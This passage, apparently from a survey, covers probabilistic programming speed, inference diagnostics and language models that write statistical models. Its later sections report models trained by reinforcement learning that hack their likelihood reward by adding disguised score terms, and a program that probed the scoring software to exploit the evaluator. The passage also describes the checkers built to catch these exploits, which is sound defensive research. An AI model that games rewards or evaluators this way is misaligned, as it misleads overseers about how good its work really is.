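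Baydin and colleagues planned to move on to Higgs boson decays, a more detailed detector and a full physics analysis. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes the project as work in progress, and in 2026 Becker and colleagues still cite the 2019 paper as their example from particle physics. The general approach has spread further. According to *GenSBI* (2026), a scientist can now combine a simulator, a neural network for inference and MCMC refinement in one software framework, although a simulator like Sherpa was not written for it.

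### What made one system faster

Becker and colleagues use the robot example to show how several improvements combine. The robot has a map of the rooms it moves through, and at each step a laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, with some error. The program models the robot's position as drifting at random and predicts the eight distances. Inference uses a particle filter, which reuses earlier computation as each measurement arrives.

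GenJAX processes the particles in parallel. The programmer writes code for one particle, and an operation called `vmap` converts it into code for an array of particles. In a separate curve-fitting test, the running time hardly changed as the number of particles grew, until the graphics card ran short of capacity. In a harder version of that test, memory began to fill at about 100,000 particles.

Compilation also saves time. GenJAX traces the Python program once with placeholders instead of numbers, keeps only the numerical operations, and compiles them for the GPU. The compiled program took 0.106 milliseconds to infer the bias of a coin from 50 flips, compared with 0.105 for code that the researchers had optimised by hand and 0.151 for NumPyro, a widely used alternative.

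The largest gain for the robot came from a better proposal. Before guessing a position, the program checks a grid of positions against the latest laser reading and then proposes a point near the best one. With this proposal, five particles tracked the robot more accurately than 200 particles did under either of two other methods. The five-particle version took 2.4 milliseconds, while the others took about 51 and 135, even though they also ran in parallel on compiled code. But because the proposal favours the single best grid point, all five particles could easily end up in the wrong room if two rooms produce similar laser readings.

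*Bayes3D* (2023) takes a similar approach to vision, as did *3DP3* (2021). It searches for the positions of objects in three dimensions, first coarsely and then finely. The paper claims that the system can learn new objects in real time from a handful of views, without neural networks.

GenJAX's speed comes with restrictions on the model. The number of passes through a loop must be known before compilation, and at every random branch the GPU computes both sides and discards one. If a model had a thousand rare faults, each in its own branch, the GPU would compute all thousand branches in every run.

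### How much size a speed-up buys

The reported speed-ups depend heavily on the comparison. In the curve-fitting test, the slowest of five alternatives took 555 times as long as GenJAX with 1,000 particles and 8,091 times as long with 10,000, as expected of software that handles particles one at a time. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves, the slowest alternative took only 26 to 48 times as long. *Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026) explains that a GPU can only speed up the calculation within each step of a chain, because each step depends on the one before, and that for small models a GPU may even be slower than an ordinary processor. Software can run thousands of chains at once, as *Joint Distributions for TensorFlow Probability* (2020) describes, but each chain still has to reach the right region separately.

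For exact inference, *Probabilistic Inference in the Era of Tensor Networks and Differential Programming* (2024) reports speed-ups of 1,000 to 10,000 times over established solvers. *A Hardware-oriented Approach for Efficient Bayesian Inference Computation and Deployment* (2026) compares GPU versions of several methods with baseline implementations that give identical results, and finds a typical gain of 2 to 2.5 times.

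Even a 10,000-fold speed-up makes little difference when inference time grows exponentially. If the time for exact inference doubles with each unit of treewidth, the speed-up allows about 13 more units. If importance sampling needs e^D samples, the speed-up allows D to rise by about 9 nats, enough for four or five more of the objects that contributed 2 nats each. A better proposal can achieve more than faster hardware because it reduces D itself. *BlackJAX* (2024), which describes a sampling library, likewise takes the view that today's models increasingly need algorithms that exploit their structure.

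Published timings also need careful reading. In an undated forum discussion, *Stan backend for NumPyro + performance comparison*, a participant points out that one comparison listed a speed-up for NumPyro on a model that NumPyro ran in 0.07 seconds and Stan in 0.02. The benchmark in *Scalable Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference of Free Energy Landscapes and Emission Functions* (2026) measures how long eight GPUs take to collect ten posterior samples. According to the paper, the compiler produces different machine code for each problem size and number of GPUs, so speed does not always increase smoothly as GPUs are added.

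### The Probabilistic Computation Project's roadmap

An undated roadmap from ProbComp, the Probabilistic Computation Project, proposes to scale up probabilistic programs much as AI companies have scaled up neural networks. Engineers would write part of the code, software would learn another part from data, and the rest would come from natural language. For a water company, engineers might write the rules for how pumps share a load, and software might learn from past records how failure rates rise with age. A language model could turn a maintenance note about a valve that sticks in frost into an extra rule. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) also argues for an "alternative scaling path" based on explicit models of people and the world, drawing mainly on cognitive science.

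According to the roadmap, programs built with these tools run at least as fast as experts' handwritten code. The GenJAX measurements largely support this for the models tested. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (Becker, Lew and colleagues, 2024) also largely supports it, reporting minimal overhead compared with handwritten code on several models that include neural networks. Both papers come from developers of the tools.

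ProbComp also claims that its tools need about a twentieth as many lines of code and that special hardware can be 100 to 10,000 times as power-efficient, but the roadmap gives no measurements or citations for either figure. ProbComp aims for real-time learning on "just tens of watts", but the Game of Life demonstration used a graphics card rated at 450 watts.

### Checking the inference

A fast answer may still be wrong, and a single accuracy figure can be weak evidence that it is right. In the Game of Life test, the task was to infer the board one step before a given board. The 93% is the share of cells that matched the given board when the researchers ran the inferred board forward. An empty board stays empty, so it would also score well whenever the given board is mostly empty. Many earlier boards may fit equally well, and the score does not measure whether the method gives each of them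 the right probability.

An error in the method might also have no visible effect on the score. The sampler updates many cells at once, which is valid only if those cells do not affect each other's probabilities. Becker and colleagues state that a cell depends only on its eight neighbours. But under the rules of the game, two cells up to two places apart can jointly determine a later cell, so each cell depends on 24 others. If the code followed the eight-cell rule, it would sample from a slightly wrong distribution.

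The most direct check is to compare results with a trusted answer. *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 147 posteriors for this purpose, but only 46 have reference samples. These tests can expose weaknesses that an average hides. The paper compares a fast approximation called Pathfinder with an older method, ADVI, on 20 of the posteriors. Pathfinder's typical error was less than half that of ADVI's simpler version on eight of them. But on a model whose posterior had several separate peaks, ADVI's error was less than a tenth of Pathfinder's.

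**Convergence diagnostics** check for signs that MCMC has not run long enough. The usual one, R-hat, compares the variation between several chains with the variation inside each, and should be close to 1. Magnusson and colleagues accept reference samples only if it is below 1.01 for every unknown. But R-hat can't reveal a region that no chain has visited. Suppose that a good seal and a worn one both explain a pump's record, that each of four chains has a 10% chance of starting near the worn seal, and that chains never cross from one explanation to the other. All four will miss the worn seal 66% of the time, and R-hat will still be close to 1.

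Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can also report *divergences*, which are numerical breakdowns that suggest a sharply curved posterior. With standard settings, Magnusson and colleagues found divergence rates of 20% and 22% for two Covid-19 models. A common cause is a funnel-shaped posterior. For example, the failure rates of 1,000 pumps might be scattered around an average by an unknown amount. If the scatter is small, all 1,000 rates must lie close together. This is the neck of the funnel, where steps that suit the wide part are too large. Several standard methods are guaranteed to sample a funnel correctly in the long run but don't do so in any practical time. Rewriting the model in terms of different unknowns often fixes the problem, but someone has to notice it first.

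**Simulation-based calibration** tests the software on invented data for which the tester knows the answer. For the pump program with its uniform prior, the test works as follows:

1. Draw a failure probability p from the prior and simulate 100 days with it.
2. Run the inference on the simulated record and take 99 independent posterior samples.
3. Count how many of them are below the true p.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

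If the software is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, because the true p and the 99 samples all come from the same posterior. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean the computed posterior is too narrow.

However, software that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass, since the true p came from the prior too. The tester can catch this error by also ranking the likelihood of the data under each value. The test also averages over everything the prior allows. Only one simulated record in 101 has no failures, so about ten of the 1,000 tests would resemble the engineer's real record. An error that affected only clean records would probably go unnoticed. Because the data come from the model itself, the test can't show whether the model fits a real pump. It can also be very slow. Repeating the 115-hour particle-physics run 1,000 times would take 13 years on one node.

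Software tests look for bugs in the inference tools. In 2018, Saikat Dutta and colleagues introduced ProbFuzz, which generates random probabilistic programs and compares the results from different systems. This comparison misses bugs that the systems share and bugs in features the generated programs do not use. Magnusson and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed collection of models whenever the software changes. Even then, with 10,000 reference samples, each estimated average has a random error of about 1% of the posterior's standard deviation, which can hide a bug with a smaller effect.

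Becker and colleagues prove that their conversion to parallel code is correct for a simplified version of the language, so the Python code could still contain errors. They describe one they had to avoid, in which the software assigns random seeds before making the code parallel and every particle receives the same random numbers. Ten thousand particles would then be copies of one, and a check for uneven weights would give a perfect result. Chains with the same seed and starting point would also agree exactly, so R-hat would not reveal the error. Simulation-based calibration would reveal it quickly, because all 99 samples would be on the same side of the true value.

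### Compared with a power grid or a city

Suppose a model of a power grid tracks ten uncertain quantities at each of 10,000 substations, every five minutes for a day. It would have 28.8 million unknowns, about 27 times as many as the Game of Life board. That number alone is not prohibitive, since GenJAX updated about 187 million cells a second. But a cell interacts only with nearby cells, whereas losing one power line immediately changes the flow in many others. A grid model would therefore allow far fewer independent updates, and each update would take much more calculation.

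The particle-physics simulator is closer in complexity, but it describes a single collision under well-tested laws, while a city's traffic also depends on what thousands of people decide to do. An analysis of 1.7 million taxi journeys shows that software can process a city's data, which is much easier than inferring every driver's intentions. Many benchmarks are far smaller. *AMARA* (2026), a design for specialised sampling chips, classifies the networks Alarm, Water and Andes, which have 37, 32 and 223 variables, as medium-scale.

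None of the benchmarks described here measures inference on a whole power grid or a city's traffic, so none shows that current systems can handle either at a known accuracy. The benchmarks also mostly measure typical values, but a safety case depends on rare ones. A reference set of 10,000 samples will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million outcome, so a method could match the reference on every reported average and still misjudge that outcome's probability by a factor of a hundred.

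## Experiments: language models that write probabilistic programs

A world model of a power grid or a city would need many rules, and Staton asked who would write them. One option is to have a language model read a description of the problem and some data, then write candidate programs. An inference engine fits each candidate to the data and scores it, and the language model revises the best ones. People would only have to describe the problem and check the result.

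A safety case needs a program that runs, predicts data it was not fitted to, and stays right when somebody intervenes or conditions change. Most experiments measure only the first two, which a program can meet without the third. For example, the pump program with a constant failure rate runs without errors. It also predicts well. If the engineer leaves out any one of the 100 clean days and fits the program to the other 99, it gives the missing day a 100/101 chance of being clean. But once the seal fails, its forecasts are badly wrong.

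### A tug-of-war from English sentences

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, proposed using language models to translate English into probabilistic programs. One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament. They showed Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, an unrelated program about diseases and symptoms. They then described the tournament sentence by sentence. People differ widely in strength, and each is lazy some percentage of the time. A team pulls with the combined strength of its members, except that a lazy member contributes only half, and the team that pulls harder wins. Codex produced a Church program with the same structure as one the researchers had written by hand. In simplified notation, with the numbers from the handwritten version:

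```
strength(player) = sample(Normal(50, 20))     # drawn once per player
laziness(player) = sample(Uniform(0, 1))      # drawn once per player
lazy(player, match) = sample(Bernoulli(laziness(player)))
pull(player, match) = strength(player) / 2  if lazy(player, match)
                      strength(player)      otherwise
```

Codex also translated news of the tournament into observations, and questions into queries. Josh beat Lio, then Alex, then both together. From 1,000 simulated tournaments that fitted these results, Church estimated Josh's strength at a little less than one standard deviation above average and gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 23.9% chance of beating him. Gabe then won. This is weak evidence about Gabe's strength if Josh is often lazy, but if Josh is rarely lazy, Gabe is probably strong. The program's inferences were correct in both cases. However, Codex had to invent numbers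 that nobody had stated, turning "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9.

Church found its answers by rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and discards the runs that don't match the observations, as Staton did for the opinion poll. By a rough calculation, one run in ten fits Josh's three wins. Gabe's upset had a 24% chance, so it rules out about three quarters of those runs. If 20 more results each had even odds, only about one run in 40 million would remain. Wong and colleagues call scaling up inference a central challenge that their paper does not address. Exact methods are too restrictive for many of their programs, and general approximate methods often fail on simple problems that a custom algorithm can solve. An expert can write a custom algorithm for a model that will be used for years, but not for one that a language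 model has just written. Wong and colleagues suggest that software could write the inference code along with the model, or use amortised inference trained on many synthetic models.

### Getting a program to run

Probabilistic programming libraries are specialised and change quickly, so language models often get the code wrong. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) asked open language models with up to 8 billion parameters to write programs in PyMC, a Python library. Only 10 to 11% of the programs produced posterior samples.

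RefineStat raised the rate to between 45 and 50% by checking each statement as the language model writes it. The software checks, for example, that the distribution exists in the library, that its parameters have the right names, and that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If a statement fails, the language model writes it again. With a different library, NumPyro, the rate roughly doubled, from about 16% to 34%. Kanda and colleagues chose small models because they take little compute to run, so these figures are a poor guide to what the largest models can do.

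A program that runs can still contain the wrong model. In one of the paper's examples, a program supplies a variance where PyMC expects a standard deviation. Both are positive numbers, so none of the checks on individual statements would catch the error.

### Predicting data left out of the fit

In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) automated the whole cycle of proposing, fitting, criticising and revising probabilistic programs. GPT-4 received a dataset with a description and wrote several PyMC programs. PyMC fitted them, and a second call to GPT-4 compared their predictions with the data and wrote advice for the next round. The best programs went back to GPT-4 as examples. The measure of quality was the *leave-one-out score*, which is the sum, over all data points, of the log probability density that a program gives to each point after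 fitting to the others.

The four small, public datasets covered test coaching in eight schools, the lengths of 27 dugongs, deaths after infant heart surgery in 12 hospitals, and falcon counts in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003. Li and colleagues also made simulated versions with and without labels, which gave twelve comparisons with programs by human experts. GPT-4's programs matched the experts' on nine, though the test was lenient because only a difference of more than four standard errors counted as a mismatch.

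On the real falcon data, GPT-4's program scored −173 and the expert's −142. Over 40 yearly counts, that difference means the expert's program gave a typical count about twice the probability density that GPT-4's did. GPT-4 had used logistic growth, a textbook population model that can't describe the decline at the start of the record. When the researchers removed the labels from the simulated falcon data, GPT-4 fitted a fourth-degree polynomial and came close to the expert. Removing the labels from the simulated surgery data hurt instead. GPT-4 no longer treated the numbers as results from separate hospitals, and its score fell to −64, against −40 for the expert. These results suggest that background knowledge can help or mislead. A good score is also not enough, because the polynomial soon rises or falls without limit outside the recorded years, and its coefficients don't correspond to anything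 a conservationist could change.

The leave-one-out scores probably overstate how well the machine-written programs predict new data, because the search selected programs by the same score that the paper reports. GPT-4 also saw all the data before writing the programs. For the dugongs, it chose a prior for the maximum length by looking at the observed lengths, so each "left-out" animal had already influenced the program.

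Li and colleagues ran a stricter test on six time series with separate test data, where GPT-4 could only combine ready-made components. GPT-4's average error across the six was 0.158, compared with 0.155 for an older automated search, 0.167 for a simple periodic model, and 0.117 for a neural forecaster. GPT-4 thus replaced a search procedure that experts had designed by hand, but its forecasts were hardly better than the simple periodic model's.

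Kanda and colleagues tested RefineStat on the same four real datasets and a simulated fifth. RefineStat runs seven diagnostic checks on each fitted program, accepts those that pass at least five, and picks the accepted program with the best leave-one-out score. If too few programs are accepted, the language model rewrites the likelihood or the prior. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model.

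| Dataset | Expert | RefineStat | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.7 |
| Dugongs | 22.4 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| Falcons | −112.6 | −114.3 | −133.3 |
| Surgery | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | −35.0 |

The paper calls RefineStat's result on the dugongs slightly lower than the expert's, but RefineStat's program gave a typical dugong's length only about 60% of the density that the expert's program gave it. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. The expert's falcon program scored −142 in Li and colleagues' experiment and −113 in the RefineStat paper, a difference almost as large as the gap that counted as a failure for GPT-4.

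The diagnostics are necessary because a high score can come from broken inference. On the simulated counts, one program that a language model wrote without RefineStat scored −21.6, better than the expert's. But its R-hat was 4.13, when it should have been close to 1, and its chains contained the equivalent of four independent samples. A search based only on scores would have chosen this program. It would also reward *likelihood hacking*, in which a program gets a high likelihood because its probabilities over possible data don't sum to one. RefineStat's threshold is fairly loose, since a program can fail two of the seven checks and still be accepted. The result that equalled the expert's on the eight schools came with 102 divergences.

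### Agreement with people

A language model can also write a program for a situation with hardly any data. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), people read short accounts of sports tournaments and judged how strong the athletes were and who would win the next match. The first two experiments had 78 and 80 participants. In the third, 20 participants read accounts with details that other people had made up, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle. The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote a new program for each account.

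The programs' answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They matched people's answers better than Llama's direct answers did, most clearly in the third experiment, although the two methods did about equally well on the biathlon.

This is evidence about how people reason, not about whether the programs are accurate, because the tournaments were fictional. In the generated code, an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 and a pulled muscle multiplies it by 0.7, but no data support either figure. The system used the first program that ran. Inference was again a bottleneck, and the third experiment used half as many samples because rejection sampling was so slow.

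They also found that the programs were too similar to one another and followed the examples in the prompt too closely. That would be a problem for level 2 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, which requires a generator to give enough credence to particular human-made models.

### Rules for games

Games let researchers test a model's accuracy directly against the real environment. WorldCoder (2024) is an agent that writes a Python program to predict what each action will do and revises it after interacting with the environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the agent can then plan by running the program, without further calls to the language model. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) instead searches a tree of possible programs and uses feedback to repair them. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a 2025 system translates a game's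 written rules into a simulator.

Most programs that language models write to model environments are deterministic. *Code World Model* (2026) mentions an exception by Curtis and colleagues, who use a language model to guide the construction of probabilistic programs for environments that the agent can only partly observe.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that even an Atari game is too complicated for a language model to describe in a single program. Their system has the language model write hundreds of small rules, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The researchers got much better results by asking for ordinary Python than for probabilistic programs, presumably because language models have seen far more of it. The system adds noise to turn each rule's prediction into a distribution, and then multiplies the distributions:

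p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

It fits the weights θ to the observed play and deletes rules with low weights. Suppose that one rule gives a pump a 90% chance of running tomorrow, another gives it 60%, and both have weight 1. The combined probability is

(0.9 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.93

which is higher than either rule's figure.

PoE-World started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a room of hazards to reach a key, it got the key and scored 100. WorldCoder scored 0, and so did PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, even after 20 million steps. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PoE-World reached −12 and WorldCoder −17. PPO scored −21 after 100,000 steps but 17 after 20 million, so the written rules beat PPO in Pong only while data were scarce. PoE-World also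 depended on software that identifies the objects on the screen, which the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game.

### When the setting changes

Piriyakulkij and colleagues then altered both games. They gave Pong three balls and three opponents, and rebuilt the room in Montezuma's Revenge with more skulls and ladders. The system got no new demonstration but could practise for up to 3,000 steps. It scored −14 in Pong and 100 in Montezuma's Revenge, almost the same as before.

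The system scored 100 despite many failures. It succeeded in five of the nine planning attempts counted on the original Montezuma's Revenge and four of the nine on the altered version. On randomly chosen frames, it predicted the entire next state of the game correctly 31% of the time in the original and 43% in the altered version. This accuracy was enough to find a key, but a verifier could not base a guarantee on it.

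Of the five studies above, only this one tests whether a program stays right after the setting changes. Li and colleagues came close with a simulated population of predators and prey. GPT-4's equations predicted later periods accurately, but the process that generated the data had not changed. Wong and colleagues' sports experiment introduced new circumstances, but Llama wrote a new program each time.

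Even PoE-World tests only a mild change, since its altered games rearrange familiar objects but keep the same rules. In a real system the rules can change, as they do when a pump's seal wears out. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that WorldCoder can transfer to new environments by editing its code. This is useful for an agent that can tolerate mistakes, but its predictions may be wrong until it makes the right edit.

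*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes AutumnBench, a benchmark in which people and five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, first explore an environment and then do tasks that depend on what they learned. A separate baseline agent has access to the environment's true program. This design can reveal gaps in understanding that next-frame prediction misses. However, the benchmark tests the reasoning models themselves, and a verifier would need the same kind of test for the programs those models write.

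### Can people audit the code?

Both *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* and *Agentic World Modeling* describe code as a kind of world model that people can verify. Dalrymple and colleagues' level 3, in which models are fully audited, depends on people being able to verify them.

Readable code makes visible some errors that nobody could find by reading a neural world model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues could see that WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the room and fire bullets that do not exist in the game. In the sports experiments, Wong and colleagues read generated programs and found some that did not average the rowers' speeds as the description required. Others did not carry an injury over to later matches until the researchers supplied functions for handling time.

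These reviewers were researchers who knew the task well. None of the five studies gave people programs with known errors and measured how many of the errors they found, so the studies' evidence about auditing is anecdotal.

Some errors are easy to miss. In one of the sports accounts, Quinn is a newcomer to canoe racing. According to Llama's background notes, an inexperienced racer puts in less effort and is "probably less strong". The published code instead defines an inexperienced racer as anyone whose effort and strength are both below certain thresholds. This drops the "probably", so Quinn can't be strong. It also reverses cause and effect, since a newcomer who lifts enough weights becomes experienced. Another excerpt passes a quantity named "variance" to a function that expects a standard deviation. The quantity may be badly named, or this may be the mistake that Kanda and colleagues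 warn about, but the excerpt doesn't show enough to tell which.

Longer programs are harder to audit. WorldCoder's faulty program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's more accurate one had over 4,000. If a program of that length contained 20 errors and a reviewer had a 90% chance of spotting each, the reviewer would have a 12% chance of finding them all. A second, equally good reviewer would raise that to 82%, but only if the two did not tend to miss the same errors. Checking PoE-World's rules one at a time also isn't enough, because its predictions depend on how the weighted rules combine, as the pump's 93% did.

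Reviewers can also run the code. If they set Quinn's strength to a high value and found that he was no longer a newcomer, they would discover the reversed definition even if they had missed it when reading the code.

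## Experiments: models trained to report a high likelihood

In *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs that get high scores, which the studies above did not do. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a language model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Within a few training steps, some of the programs had scores that no genuine probability model could reach.

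These programs were examples of *likelihood hacking*, meaning that their probabilities for all possible data sets did not add up to one. For continuous data, the densities must integrate to one.

### One coin toss

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p:

```
p = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
observe(Bernoulli(p), toss)
```

The marginal likelihood of heads is the average of p, which is 1/2. Tails also gets 1/2, so the total is 1.

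Most probabilistic languages also have an instruction that adds any number to the log-likelihood. Adding log 2 gives heads and tails a "probability" of 1 each, for a total of 2, and raises the log marginal likelihood from −0.69 to 0 however the coin lands. The posterior for p stays the same, so the program predicts the next toss no better than before.

Observing the same toss twice also makes the total differ from one. Heads then gets the average of p², which is 1/3, and tails also gets 1/3, for a total of 2/3. This lowers the score, but it still counts as likelihood hacking because the definition covers any total other than one. With continuous data, double-counting can raise the score. Suppose a gauge measures a pump's pressure with a standard error of 0.01 bar. A reading close to the predicted value has a density of about 40, and using it twice gives about 1,600. In millibars, the density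 is about 0.04, so double-counting lowers the score.

Languages allow these constructs because they are useful. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) describes writing a model without making its total equal one as convenient and flexible. A constant factor doesn't affect the posterior, because it cancels when an algorithm such as MCMC compares values of the unknowns. Statisticians also use the extra term to express expert knowledge or a likelihood the language doesn't provide. These constructs become a problem when the model's author is rewarded for a high marginal likelihood.

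### Training on three tosses

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to write PyMC programs. For each prompt, they drew a coin with a random bias and tossed it three times. At each training step, Qwen wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts, or 800 in total. The reward was the log marginal likelihood of the three tosses, estimated with sequential Monte Carlo and capped at 20. They ran the experiment twice, for 29 and 28 steps.

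Three tosses have only eight possible outcomes, so the researchers could test for hacking directly. Every five steps, they took five to ten programs, ran each on all eight data sets, and added up the probabilities. They flagged totals outside roughly 0.95 to 1.05, a range that allowed for errors in the estimates. A clearly positive reward also shows that a program is hacking, because the log of a probability is never above zero.

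At step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run failed the test. The totals for the two runs were as follows.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| With an added score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| With a positive reward | 64 (0.4%) | 42 (0.2%) |
| At the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

A reward of 20 corresponds to a "probability" of at least 485 million.

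The simplest exploit added a constant of 9.21, which multiplies every probability by about 10,000. Other programs added terms that depend on p, which also distort the posterior. One added −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶) under the name "bias_prior" and reached the cap. With a uniform prior and exact inference, such a program would put the chance of heads at about one in a million even after three heads in a row.

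Another program had no added term but calculated the probability of each toss from the toss itself. In exact arithmetic it gives every data set a probability of 1, so the probabilities sum to 8. Its reward would be exactly 0, so a search for positive rewards would miss it. Such a search can also miss a program with a small bonus. One program added log 4 to its score and still had a reward of −0.51.

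Some of the added terms had names such as "regularisation" or "smoothness", which Karwowski and colleagues describe as camouflage. Human programmers commonly use these names for such terms, so the names are weak evidence of an intent to deceive. But a reviewer reading the code could easily take the terms for normal practice.

The researchers had seven language models without this training write 1,400 programs, and a rough classifier found exploits in 0.8% of them. The trained model, Qwen3-4B, had much higher rates of 4.6% and 3.6%, but it was not among the seven, so its rate before training is unknown. One exploit with a reward of 7.6 appeared at step 0, presumably before training had changed the model. Training may have mostly reinforced existing behavior rather than taught new behavior. The totals also don't show whether exploits were still becoming more common when the runs ended.

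A longer experiment had mixed results on that question. Karwowski and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters for 200 steps to write Stan programs for a simple regression. They rewarded the model based on each program's score on eight data points that the program had not been fitted to. One program added the sum of its squared errors to its score, so its score rose as its predictions got worse. It scored 1,842, while the average was about −3. Using new data to score the program did not prevent this, because the program added the bonus on any data.

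Such programs kept appearing, but training did not converge on them. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in their frequency included zero. By the end, only about 5% of the programs were distinct, and most appeared to be ordinary regressions. One of the prompts also recommended a "compact high-score pattern" that scored the same data twice, so the language model did not have to discover that trick.

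### Three rules that keep the total at one

Adding up every possible data set works for three tosses. A hundred days of pump records have 2^100 possibilities, so a checker needs some other way to know the total. Karwowski and colleagues designed a small language in which every program has a total of one. It has the following rules:

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, in an *observe* instruction. After that, it may use the value like any other number.
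2. A program may not add anything else to its score.
3. Every distribution must itself have a total of one. A program may mix two distributions with weights that add up to one, but it may not simply add their densities.

An if-then choice must not depend on a data point the program has yet to observe, and both branches must use the same data points.

Two days of the pump program show why these rules are enough. For any fixed p, the probabilities of the two outcomes on day 2 are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1 whatever happened on day 1. That leaves the sum over day 1, which is also 1. The total is still 1 after averaging over the prior for p.

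The full proof applies the same reasoning to every way of building a program. Drawing an unknown uses no data and has a total of one. When one part of a program follows another, summing over the later part's data gives one, and then summing over the earlier part's data also gives one. The total for an if-then choice is a weighted average of two totals of one. If a program uses a toss twice, the first step of the argument fails, because p² + (1 − p)² is less than 1 unless p is 0 or 1.

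The log score is proper only when forecasts are valid probabilities, which these rules guarantee. A program with a higher expected score on fresh data is then always closer to the true distribution in KL divergence.

### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

SafePyMC applies some of these rules to PyMC. It inspects a model after Python has built it and rejects any that contains an added score term, uses an unrestricted custom density, or fails to observe the data supplied. In a test, it accepted the one honest program and rejected all 20 exploits, which the researchers had picked from the highest-scoring programs. Banning PyMC's score term was enough to catch all 20. In a wider check of 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had positive rewards. The paper does not report how many honest programs SafePyMC rejected in that check.

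SafePyMC's stated rules would allow the program that predicts each toss from itself, since that program has no added term, uses a standard distribution and observes the right data. More rules could exclude it, but Python lets running code alter almost any object, including the model's internals, so Karwowski and colleagues conclude that no such checker can be complete.

Stan has a more restricted syntax, and SafeStan checks the source code before the program runs. Each data variable the model is meant to explain must appear exactly once as the target of a built-in distribution, and the program may not use it before that point. Each unknown needs exactly one prior, also from a built-in distribution. SafeStan also bans Stan's instruction for adding to the score, and together these rules exclude the self-predicting program.

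The researchers also used a lightweight version of SafeStan during 12 steps of training. Software translated the PyMC programs into Stan, and the checker penalised eight of 4,800, five of them only because a comment mentioned the banned PyMC term. None of the 218 programs sampled from this run failed the eight-data-set test, compared with 11 of 961 in six runs without a checker. Even if the checker had no effect, a sample of 218 would contain no failures about 8% of the time. In their August 2026 abstract, Karwowski and colleagues claim that SafeStan "suppresses" hacking under optimisation pressure. The theorem supports that claim better than this run does, but it is about the idealised language, and nobody has proved that SafeStan's code enforces its rules.

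The rules also exclude some legitimate models. The researchers collected 1,163 existing Stan models and asked a language model to translate them. Of these, 721 (62%) needed at most minor changes, and the researchers checked those translations by running both versions. They project that two changes to the rules would raise the figure to 79.5%. A built-in way to write mixtures would admit 40 more models, and replacing flat priors over all real numbers, which have no finite total, with very wide ordinary priors would admit another 164. However, the width of such a prior is arbitrary. If the data determine the unknown fairly precisely, doubling the width roughly halves the marginal likelihood but hardly changes the posterior, so the score would partly depend on that arbitrary choice.

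Safety engineers need some of the remaining models, such as those for incomplete lifetimes, where some of the pumps in a record have not yet failed. Stan users often write the likelihoods for these models with the instruction that SafeStan bans. SafeStan could offer them as built-in distributions, but someone would have to add and verify each one.

### Attacks on the scoring software

The language models in these experiments were small, the main runs were short, and the data, three coin tosses, were about as simple as data can be. No one appears to have independently replicated the results yet. A stronger model might find exploits that these models did not, including ways to attack the software that computes the score without changing the probabilities.

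*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports an attempt to exploit the evaluator in another kind of automated discovery. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task, and one of them searched the running software for the functions that would evaluate it and tried to use them to test candidate answers before choosing one. The researchers found this by reading the code. They then discarded every result above 0.015, since genuine solutions generally reached no more than about 0.01. That filter would also remove a real breakthrough, and it would keep any cheat that scored below the cutoff. A PyMC program is ordinary Python, so it could attempt the same thing. Karwowski and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for this kind of attack in one of their runs, and it found none in 9,203 programs.

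Some other evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models.

Models can also gain reward through numerical error. A checker can establish that a program's exact total probability is one, but the reward is only an estimate. If 160 programs are equally good and the estimates of their log scores have a typical error of 1, the best-looking program will appear about 2.7 better than it is, and training will favour programs whose scores are hard to estimate. The safe language does not prevent this, and Karwowski and colleagues also exclude failures such as numerical overflow from its guarantee.

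### Normalised and still wrong

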